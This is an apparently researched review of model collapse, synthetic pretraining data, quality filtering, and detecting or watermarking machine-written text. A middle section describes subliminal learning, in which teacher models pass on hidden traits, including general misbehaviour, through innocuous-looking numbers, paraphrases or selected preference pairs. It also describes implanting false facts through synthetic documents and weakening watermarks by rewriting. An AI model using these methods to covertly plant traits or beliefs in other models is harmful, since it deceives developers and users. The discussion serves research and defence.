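Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied when accumulating data prevents collapse in models fitted by maximum likelihood, with *n* new items added each round. Under certain conditions, the error in the model's parameters stays at roughly 1/√*n* however many rounds there are, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of items per round has to increase with the number of rounds, but only very slowly, as a power of that number's logarithm.

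The conditions, slightly simplified, are:

- Every candidate model gives some probability to the same set of outcomes, and no two candidates are identical.
- Small changes in a model's parameters change its log-probabilities smoothly.
- The data can reveal any small change in the parameters near their true values.

Without such conditions, accumulation can fail even for a method that works well on real data. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of models in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the training set still contains all the original data. In another family, the models always collapse eventually, and using more data per round barely delays the collapse.

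They argue that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. This is reasonable for the first two, since a language model gives every token some probability and common training methods keep its parameters from becoming extreme. The last condition is more doubtful, because large networks usually have many parameters that can change together without affecting the output. Still, the families for which accumulation fails are artificial constructions, so although they disprove the claim that it always works, they are weak evidence that it will fail for language models.

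Accumulation can also fail before anyone fits the final model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study programs that first choose the relevant variables. This step is common when there are far more variables than samples, as in one of their datasets, which has 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 samples. When the program is trained on labels that earlier models produced, it discards variables that it would have kept with real labels, and the final model can never use them. Accumulation prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones. If the ranking has reversed, more data will make the program produce the wrong order more consistently.

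### One outside data point

A theorem by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, sounds much more reassuring. They prove that a single outside data point per round can be enough to prevent collapse, however much data the model generates. The theorem covers exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes coin tosses and Poisson counts (the number of times something happens in a fixed period).

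In each round, the model trains on many of its own samples and *m* samples from an outside source. If nothing else constrains the model, the long-run probability that it has parameters θ is proportional to exp(−2*mD*), where *D* measures how far the model with those parameters is from the source. With *m* = 0, the model ends up producing only a few possibilities because nothing pulls it back towards the source, but even one outside sample per round can keep it varying around the source forever. The formula doesn't depend on the number of self-generated samples.

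However, a model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the data are Poisson counts with a true average of 10, and each round of training includes *m* outside counts. The long-run variance of the model's estimate is then 10/(2*m*), the same as for an average of 2*m* real counts. A model that trains each round on a million of its own samples and one outside count is therefore about as accurate as a model fitted to two real counts. Its estimate is typically off by about 2.2, while a model fitted to 1,000 real counts would be off by about 0.1.

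The theorem does not justify training a language model on almost no human data. It requires outside data in every round, not just at the start. A single count is informative about a model with one parameter, but a language model has billions and has to learn many unrelated things, so one page about church towers will not keep its knowledge of tax law from drifting. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they assume.

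Experiments with more complex models suggest that the human share has to be much larger. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) trained diffusion models for 20 rounds on a mixture of the models' own output and fresh real data. They used artificial data with ten dimensions. The output became more and more scattered with 10% fresh data, degraded moderately with 50% and remained stable with 90%.

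Their theory explains the pattern. If α is the share of fresh data, an error from *k* rounds ago has a weight of (1 − α)²ᵏ in the current total. When every round adds the same error, the total eventually levels off at about 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%. These figures are approximate, because the theory holds only up to constant factors and for small errors. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share is not enough.

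The regression results also assume that the truth never changes. Human text saved from 2019 can help later models keep their grammar and general knowledge, but it contains nothing about the events of 2026. Developers will need new human writing as well, and much of it will be on sites that also publish machine text.

### Tests closer to real pretraining

Few of these experiments resemble the way developers update a large language model. The closest is in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues. They built collapsebench, a framework that automates the repeated cycle of selecting data, training a model and generating new text. They used it to study continual pretraining, in which developers pretrain an existing model further on new text.

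When a large share of the data was synthetic, the models' accuracy fell consistently over the rounds. Selecting the synthetic data more carefully, as a developer would, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. These results make it harder to dismiss model collapse as a product of unrealistic experiments. But they apply to mixtures high in synthetic data, so they don't establish what happens when about a quarter of web pages contain some machine text and developers filter those pages before training.

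Minchev and colleagues measured accuracy, which is useful because average loss can hide factual errors. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline in which a model's answers become less accurate while its writing remains fluent. Most of the accumulation experiments reported only average loss, so they could have missed such a decline.

Studies of a single round of pretraining give mixed results. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, language models did worse as the synthetic share of their pretraining data rose. The paper proposes starting from human documents and changing only some of their tokens, which keeps most of the human text in the training set. By contrast, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic data need not make a model worse. The right kind in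 the right proportion helped substantially, while textbook-style data showed some of the patterns of collapse. Differences in the kind of synthetic text probably explain part of the disagreement, and the percentage of synthetic data doesn't measure those differences.

### Keeping old data and removing new data

Machine-generated content can make later models worse, but how much worse depends heavily on whether developers still have the original data. In the regression example, keeping that data reduces the tenth model's error from 10 times the first model's to 1.55 times. Leaving out all the machine output as well reduces the error to the same level as the first model's. Keeping the original data therefore provides about 94% of the improvement.

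The exact split would differ for a language model, and the remaining improvement may still be worth having. Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that it is, at least for a developer with plenty of good original data and an easy way to recognise weak machine output. The developer can get this improvement by leaving that output out of the training set, and deleting the stored copies would add nothing. A developer who can take only one precaution should secure copies of existing human text rather than try to remove machine text from later web pages.

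## Whether machine authorship is the right reason to exclude a text

AI developers remove machine-generated text from their web data and also spend money producing more of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it filters "batched auto-generated and templated content" out of web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. Nvidia has published a pretraining corpus in which a language model wrote three in ten tokens.

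These practices are compatible if developers object to the quality of web text and not its origin. For training, a text's quality depends on whether it is correct and whether it adds anything new to the training set. A developer who makes synthetic data chooses the source material, sets the task, and can check and select the results. With a chatbot page from the open web, the developer doesn't know which model wrote it, what the prompt was or whether anybody read the result.

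### Rewriting web pages on purpose

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) built Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* corpus from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the English text, removed duplicates and ranked every document with three quality classifiers, keeping the best of its three ranks. They then sorted the documents into 20 buckets and tested each bucket by training a partly trained model further on it. They used the results to group the buckets into five quality levels.

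The team used Mistral NeMo, a fairly small model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite the documents at the top and bottom levels. The model turned 403 billion tokens of noisy text from the bottom level into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia. It turned 451 billion tokens from the top level into about 1.5 trillion, because it rewrote each document in up to five forms, including question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts. It worked on short segments, since it tended to drop details from long ones. The finished corpus has 4.4 trillion original tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

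Su and colleagues trained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each to measure the effect of the synthetic text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Training mixture | Reported average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, including low-quality documents | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with low-quality documents rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| High-quality documents, repeated eight times | 55.8 | 53.4 |
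| The same, with four repeats replaced by synthetic text | 56.7 | 53.6 |

The gains are modest, but on most of the tests a machine's version of a bad page was better training material than the page itself, so a rule against machine text would have excluded the better version. The drop in MMLU is a reason for caution, though. Su and colleagues suspect that rewriting introduced some false statements, and they did not check the rewritten text for accuracy. Their automatic checks only removed incomplete or very short outputs and tidied the formatting, so the benefit came mostly from the choice of source and task.

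The same model can produce more or less useful training data depending on its task. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used one Mistral model both to rewrite Common Crawl pages and to write new textbook chapters on topics taken from such pages. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook chapters on their own did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds did not. Rewriting probably works better because the facts and much of the variety come from the original page, while a textbook chapter depends on what the model already knows.

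The most extreme example is SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the AI company PleIAs generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a single large model produced a narrow range of questions even with varied instructions. PleIAs therefore trained a separate model to write the questions and randomly chose the type, difficulty and imagined user for each one. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models trained on them would not learn to answer everything confidently.

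Models trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than models trained with about the same compute on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs. Some of that lead must come from the stronger model whose answers PleIAs used to train its text generators, and some from the similarity between SYNTH's questions and the tests. The SYNTH models also did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. Even so, these results would be hard to explain if machine authorship alone made text unfit for training.

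### What happens without a pipeline

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this design work to test what a model could gain from its own text. The experiments used models from the open OLMo-2 family with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote a billion tokens, either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then trained on them. After three rounds, every version had a lower average test score and a higher perplexity on the original corpus than at the start.

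| Text used to train OLMo-2 7B | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Own text, one round | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Own text, one round, keeping the middle third by perplexity | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Own text, three rounds | 58.6 | 11.84 |

For the filtered versions, the team generated three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The best filter returned the average score to its starting level, but none raised it above that. The losses are small compared with those in the closed loops, partly because a billion tokens is a small amount compared with the text OLMo-2 had already trained on. When the team used a billion tokens of real text instead, the 7B model improved and the 13B model's average held steady, so the training settings did not cause the losses.

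Filtering on a property other than authorship may protect variety. In *No Model Required* (2026), a filter that measured the unpredictability of each text's word sequence left 42% more distinct three-word sequences after six generations than no filter did. Filtering by the model's own probabilities, which is close to what Nakamura and colleagues tried, did not significantly help variety. More variety does not necessarily mean better models, however, since Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of the synthetic text and test scores. GPT-4o rated the original corpus above the synthetic text in most comparisons, though, and the margin grew each round.

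They conclude that the gains other researchers report from self-improvement come from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". This is an inference, since they did not run a successful pipeline and remove its parts one by one. The conclusion fits the evidence from Nemotron-CC and SYNTH, where people selected the source documents and wrote the tasks.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, give a mathematical account of when synthetic examples help. In a linear model, their value is the information they add minus the damage from random and systematic errors. The simplest case is a single quantity that someone estimates by averaging *n* real measurements and *m* synthetic ones. If both kinds have noise variance σ² and the synthetic ones are all off by δ, the expected squared error has the same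 two parts as in Dohmatob and colleagues' regression:

σ²/(*n* + *m*) + δ²(*m*/(*n* + *m*))²

Suppose σ² is 1 and δ is 0.1. With 100 real measurements, adding 100 synthetic ones lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.0075. With 1,000 real measurements, adding 1,000 synthetic ones raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. Synthetic data of the same quality can therefore help a developer who has little real data and harm one who has plenty. Kazdan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 2.

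Ba and colleagues also prove that if the real data don't cover part of the task, a developer can't tell from the synthetic labels alone whether they are right or systematically wrong. For that part, the developer needs an outside source of truth, such as a small set of trusted examples.

### The case for not filtering at all

Even if quality is the right criterion, a stricter quality filter may not be better. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a Common Crawl collection, often passing over the same text many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it, or about 14 million tokens.

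With the smallest model, unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. Larger samples required more training. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters that kept 13% of the text, after roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, or about ten over 10 billion.

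When Mohri and colleagues trained models on additional documents whose words were in random order, the larger models ended up better than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the words are connected. Strings of random letters contain nothing useful, but they did less damage as models grew. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

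Mohri and colleagues predict from these runs that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb on the full collection of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest current pretraining runs. A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with four passes over the collection, the prediction implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. It also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. Filtering is still worthwhile for anyone training a model now, as Mohri and colleagues say themselves.

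Their collection also ends before 2023, so it contains little chatbot text, and they say the effect of adding more is unclear. They do expect harm from text that is well written but false. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. To check for such text, they searched the collection for pages related to questions on four academic subjects. On astronomy, they found about 14 pages that supported the correct answer for every one that contradicted it. That is reassuring about the web of 2022, but chatbots can produce plausible errors much faster than people can, so the balance could change.

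Ordinary filters would be little help against such errors, because they miss even obvious nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces one page in FineWeb to Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of randomly generated text. The page has the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. In the researchers' own copy of the FineWeb pipeline, 3% of archived maze pages got through. Such pages would probably do little harm to a large model, as was the case with the scrambled documents. Fluent false pages would be even harder for these filters to catch, and more harmful.

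### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The best argument for considering origin comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
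2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on that behavior through numbers.

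Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary prose. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, but a reader checking the paraphrases for errors or bias would have found almost nothing wrong.

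Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it picks. As the student learns to predict those numbers, its activity shifts in nearly the same direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, this shift makes it love owls too. Other models represent owls differently, so the numbers seldom have that effect on them. According to earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the signal lies in the few places where teachers with different traits would have picked different tokens.

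A shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models and counted how many students favoured the animal more than every untreated student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, with a median increase of 35.3 points among those that did. When the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

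The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it. They found no effect when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when updating all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

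These experiments provide only weak support for removing all machine text from web data. They use thousands of examples from a single teacher with a single trait, while the web mixes the output of many models following many instructions. A model pretrained from scratch also shares no base model with the models that wrote that text. The risk is much more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own output or that of a closely related model.

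Such a company needs to know which model wrote the text and how that model behaves, and it can't learn either from a label that only marks the text as machine-written. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits. Screening the data may also become possible, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that blocked the transfer of traits without harming performance on the intended task.

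Even a complete record of authorship would not show when a model has passed on a trait by selecting data. Preference data consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better, and developers use them to adjust a model's behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a technique in which a model with a hidden instruction scores existing pairs, and researchers keep the highest-scoring ones. Training on the selected pairs passes on the instructed trait, even to a different kind of model. People could have written all the answers, since the selecting model only needs to score them.

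### A spam page, a proof and a page of invented facts

A rule based on origin and a filter based on writing quality give different results for three kinds of text.

| Text | Rule against machine text | Filter for writing quality | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam written by a person | Keeps it | Removes it | Wasteful or harmful for most models |
| Correct proof written by a machine | Removes it | Probably keeps it | Useful if it adds something new |
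| Fluent page of facts invented by a machine | Removes it | Keeps it | Harmful |

Human authorship doesn't make spam good training material. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports a lasting decline in models that were further pretrained on junk posts from Twitter/X. This need not contradict the results on scrambled documents, because Mohri and colleagues trained models from scratch on mixtures and allowed them as much computing as they needed. A developer with a limited budget has good reason to leave spam out, whoever wrote it.

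A proof is easier to judge because a reader or a proof-checking program can verify each step. Once it has passed, there is mostly no reason left to distrust its author. It might still be redundant, since the thousandth proof of the same theorem adds little. A small doubt also remains because Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning could pass traits through a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. That would matter if a badly behaved model related to the new one had written many of the proofs, but it is a poor reason to reject one proof from an unrelated model.

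An origin rule works best on the page of invented facts, which is harmful but would pass a filter for writing quality. The rule doesn't check whether the facts are true, however, so it would keep the same page if a human hoaxer had written it. Recognizing that a text is artificial doesn't seem to stop a model from learning its false claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that stated false facts. Before this training, the model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic when asked, but training on them still implanted the facts.

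Machine authorship can still be a useful warning sign when nobody can check the content. No dataset builder can verify billions of pages, and a chatbot page that nobody has read may well be less reliable than the average human one. But this would justify excluding machine pages only where they are wrong often enough to make losing the good ones worthwhile. When the content can be checked directly, as the proof can, the result of that check should override the author's identity.

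## Telling machine-written text from human text

Anyone who wants to exclude machine-written text, or just treat it with suspicion, first has to identify it. The evidence can come from the date when an archive saved the page, the page's source, a mark the AI system added to its output, or the wording itself. For most pages saved since 2022, the wording is the only evidence, and programs that classify text by its wording misclassify both human and machine text.

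### Pages saved before ChatGPT

A page that an archive saved before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, almost certainly contains no chatbot text. The archive's crawler records the save date, so a site owner can't change it as easily as a date printed on the page.

Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from crawls between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two. It might have missed the clumsier output of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which reached the web before 2022, but few people were using those models. Visokay and colleagues set their cut-off at January 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models came into circulation. Using ChatGPT's release instead would make little difference, because only five of their 71 crawls fall between the two dates. Neither date excludes machine translations or template articles such as Lsjbot's, which are older than chatbots.

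The drawback of a date rule is that it discards a lot of human writing. Applied to the August 2026 crawl, it would discard about 76 human pages for every 24 that contain machine text, although older snapshots will hold copies of some of the human pages. A date cut-off is therefore a good way to build a clean reference collection, but not the whole corpus for a model that people will ask about current events.

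### Trusted sources

A developer could instead keep only pages from sources that probably write their own text. Machine text is rarest on .edu and .gov sites, at about 6% of pages, but those sites are a small part of the web. They supplied fewer than 3% of the English-only pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled from before 2022.

Newspapers would add a lot of text, but not all of it is human-written. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Jenna Russell and others of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. Russell and her colleagues found signs of AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

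A named author doesn't prove that a person wrote the text either. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

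### Watermarks and signed metadata

An AI system can mark its text as it writes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one such design in 2023. At each step, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red", and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

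Suppose a passage has 200 tokens. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If a model picks green 70% of the time, the passage has about 140, or 5.7 standard deviations above the human average. Chance would produce that less than once in ten million passages. With only 20 tokens, the same rate gives an excess of 1.8 standard deviations, too small to rely on.

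This kind of watermark survives copying and text extraction because it consists of the words themselves, but rewriting damages it. A green token is sure to stay green only if both it and the token before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces half the tokens at random, only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs stay intact, and the expected number of green tokens drops from 140 to 110, which is only 1.4 standard deviations above the human average. A dataset builder would also need the key, or access to a checking service, from every company whose text might be in the corpus.

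Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that states which tool made the file and how people have changed it since. A digital signature reveals any later tampering. The record works well for a photograph shared as a single file, but it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from one page to another. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note that provenance information is usually stored in separate metadata like this.

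Even on an original page, text extraction would remove a provenance mark stored in the code. Penedo and colleagues document that each entry in FineWeb consists of the main text and eight other fields, including the web address, the crawl date and the location of the archived file. A user can therefore filter FineWeb by date or source, but the dataset has no field for a provenance mark. The archived file still contains the page's original code, so a builder could look for marks there, as long as nobody has deleted the file. Extraction might keep a visible note such as "written with AI" or remove it along with the menus, depending on its position.

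### Laws that require marks

Marks will be of little use unless most AI companies add them, and some governments now require them to. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. People who use these systems professionally must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, as SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

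These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* specifies that this extension covered the marking duty. The deadline has passed, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the obligations in Article 50. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the code distinguishes mandatory measures from recommended and optional ones. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 50.

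China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on content that might mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label.

The laws will be of limited benefit to dataset builders for some years. Neither adds marks to text published before it took effect, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can often turn marking off. The EU's marking duty also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, so a lot of AI-edited text will never carry a mark. A valid mark is good evidence that a machine wrote the text, but the lack of one is hardly any evidence that a person did.

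### Two kinds of detector

When text has no mark, a builder has to judge it by its wording. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors that do this in different ways.

Open Pangram is a classifier made by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on examples labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. It may do worse on kinds of text that were missing from those examples. It scored almost perfectly on test passages from the same collection as its training data, but Visokay and colleagues left these out when they measured its catch rate on fully generated English text. Including them would have raised that rate from 72.5% to 89.9%.

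Binoculars needs no labelled examples. Machine text is usually easy for language models to predict, so it has a low perplexity. But an article on an unusual subject is hard to predict no matter who wrote it. To correct for this, Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other on the same passage. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

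The catch rates below come from collections of known machine text, and the false-positive rates come from web pages saved before 2022.

| Text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine text caught** | | |
| English, fully machine-written | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English, written by a person and a model together | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Other languages, fully machine-written | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| **Human pages wrongly flagged** | | |
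| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English mixed with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Visokay and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1% of the human text in a standard English test collection. On real English-only pages, the rate was three times as high for Binoculars and four and a half times as high for Open Pangram. Open Pangram also flagged more than a quarter of bilingual pages, and its false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. Anyone using a detector on web data should first measure its false positive rate on old web pages of the same kind, because the developer's figure could be badly wrong.

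Detectors' catch rates may not hold on the web. The share of machine-written web pages that Binoculars flags was estimated to be between 6 percentage points lower and 4 points higher than the share of human-written pages it flags, depending on the type of page. Random guessing would produce a difference of zero.

Binoculars caught so little machine text in languages other than English that it was not run on the non-English pages in the web sample. The test set covers only eight non-English languages, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the test collections included. A filter with these detection rates would leave most of the machine text in a non-English corpus.

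Better detectors exist, such as Pangram 4, which caught 70.8% of the same non-English texts. It flagged two of the 20,100 old pages, compared with 1,593 for Open Pangram. Pangram 4 is priced by the word, so Visokay and colleagues used it only to check their results.

### Filtering a million pages

Suppose a builder filters 1,000,000 pages, of which 24% are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text removes 216,000 machine-written pages and 7,600 human ones. Of the 776,400 pages that remain, 24,000, or about 3%, are machine-written.

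If the false-positive rate is 5% instead, the filter removes 38,000 human pages. The share of machine text in the remaining pages barely changes, so a builder who looks only at the finished corpus would not notice the extra loss. The table repeats the calculation with error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured.

| Filter | Machine pages removed | Human pages removed | Machine share of the rest |
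|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 216,000 | 7,600 | 3.1% |
| 90% caught, 5% wrongly flagged | 216,000 | 38,000 | 3.2% |
| Open Pangram's rates for English-only pages | 172,800 | 34,200 | 8.5% |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars must both flag the page | 138,600 | 2,300 | 11.8% |
| Pangram 4 | 209,000 | 76 | 3.9% |

Requiring two detectors to flag a page protects human writing because the detectors make unrelated mistakes on it. Both flagged only 5,278 of 1.77 million old English pages, about the number expected if their mistakes were independent. The requirement also means catching less machine-written text. The table assumes a catch rate of 58%, which comes from the test collection, but the true rate would be well below that because Binoculars does so badly on real web pages.

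The figures in Pangram 4's row are also optimistic. Its 87% catch rate is calculated from its results on texts that Open Pangram had caught or missed, and most of the models that wrote those texts date from around 2023. Still, the rate suggests that cost may be the main obstacle to accurate filtering in English.

A detector's results also depend on how common machine text is in the collection. In a million .gov pages, of which about 5.8% contain machine text, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate would remove 52,200 machine pages and 47,100 human ones. Among pages from before 2022, nearly everything it removed would be human, so it makes sense to run a detector where machine text is common and to leave older snapshots unfiltered.

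### Why AI-edited text is harder

All of these calculations treat a page as written either by a person or by a machine. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot revised is both, and may not look like the machine text a detector has learned to recognise.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* compares about 5,000 human texts in English with 40,000 generated by eight language models and 273,000 edited by three models. It measures each text on 14 features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, by about two standard deviations, and a more even spread of words, by about one. Editing increased variety only slightly and made the spread less even. It mainly lowered the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, and that share only weakly distinguishes generated text from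 human text.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on these measures to see how well they separate the three kinds of text, and compared it with EditLens, the research detector that Visokay and colleagues call Open Pangram. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

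| Comparison | Style measures | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A human text edited by a chatbot is much closer in style to the original than to anything a chatbot writes from scratch, so a detector built for generated text will miss a lot of editing. EditLens does far better because it was trained on edited examples. It caught 91% of edited texts with its threshold set to flag 5% of human ones.

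That result may make EditLens look better than it is, because the study took its editing instructions from the paper that introduced the detector. The instructions also asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of each text, so they hardly cover light edits such as fixing typos. Style measures distinguished human text from the output of most of the eight models with more than 92% accuracy, but accuracy was only 79% for the largest of OpenAI's open models and for GPT-5.4-mini.

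A builder has to decide how much machine wording is too much before a detector's error rates on edited text mean anything, and even a perfect detector wouldn't settle that question. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on documents in which they knew the share of tokens that a model had written. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which that share was below a quarter. Those flags are correct if the question is whether AI took part, but a filter that acts on them discards documents that are mostly human-written. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which a model had written more than three-quarters of the tokens, so a filter that relied on it would keep most of them.

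### Scoring a whole corpus

Sometimes the builder only needs to know whether a batch of pages contains a lot of machine text. This is easier than judging each page, because errors on single pages partly cancel out. Suppose machine text shifts some measure of style by half a standard deviation. That shift is almost useless for classifying a single page. But if 24% of a batch is machine-written, the batch's average shifts by 0.12 standard deviations, while the random error in the average of *N* pages is 1/√*N* standard deviations. The shift is about as large as the error with 100 pages, and 12 times as large with 10,000.

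Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine three such measures: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They also measure a sample of text from before chatbots, and the batch's score is its distance from that sample:

*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

*f* is the batch's three measurements, *μ* is their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how much they vary, individually and together, in clean text. A batch counts as suspicious if its score is higher than those of nearly all clean batches. The method doesn't need examples of machine text or access to the model that wrote it.

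The combined score ranked 36 small collections with known amounts of machine-like text almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.93. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. The machine-like text consisted of repetitive sentences that the researchers had written by hand. This makes vocabulary an unusually good clue, so the test can't show whether the combined score would work better on fluent chatbot text.

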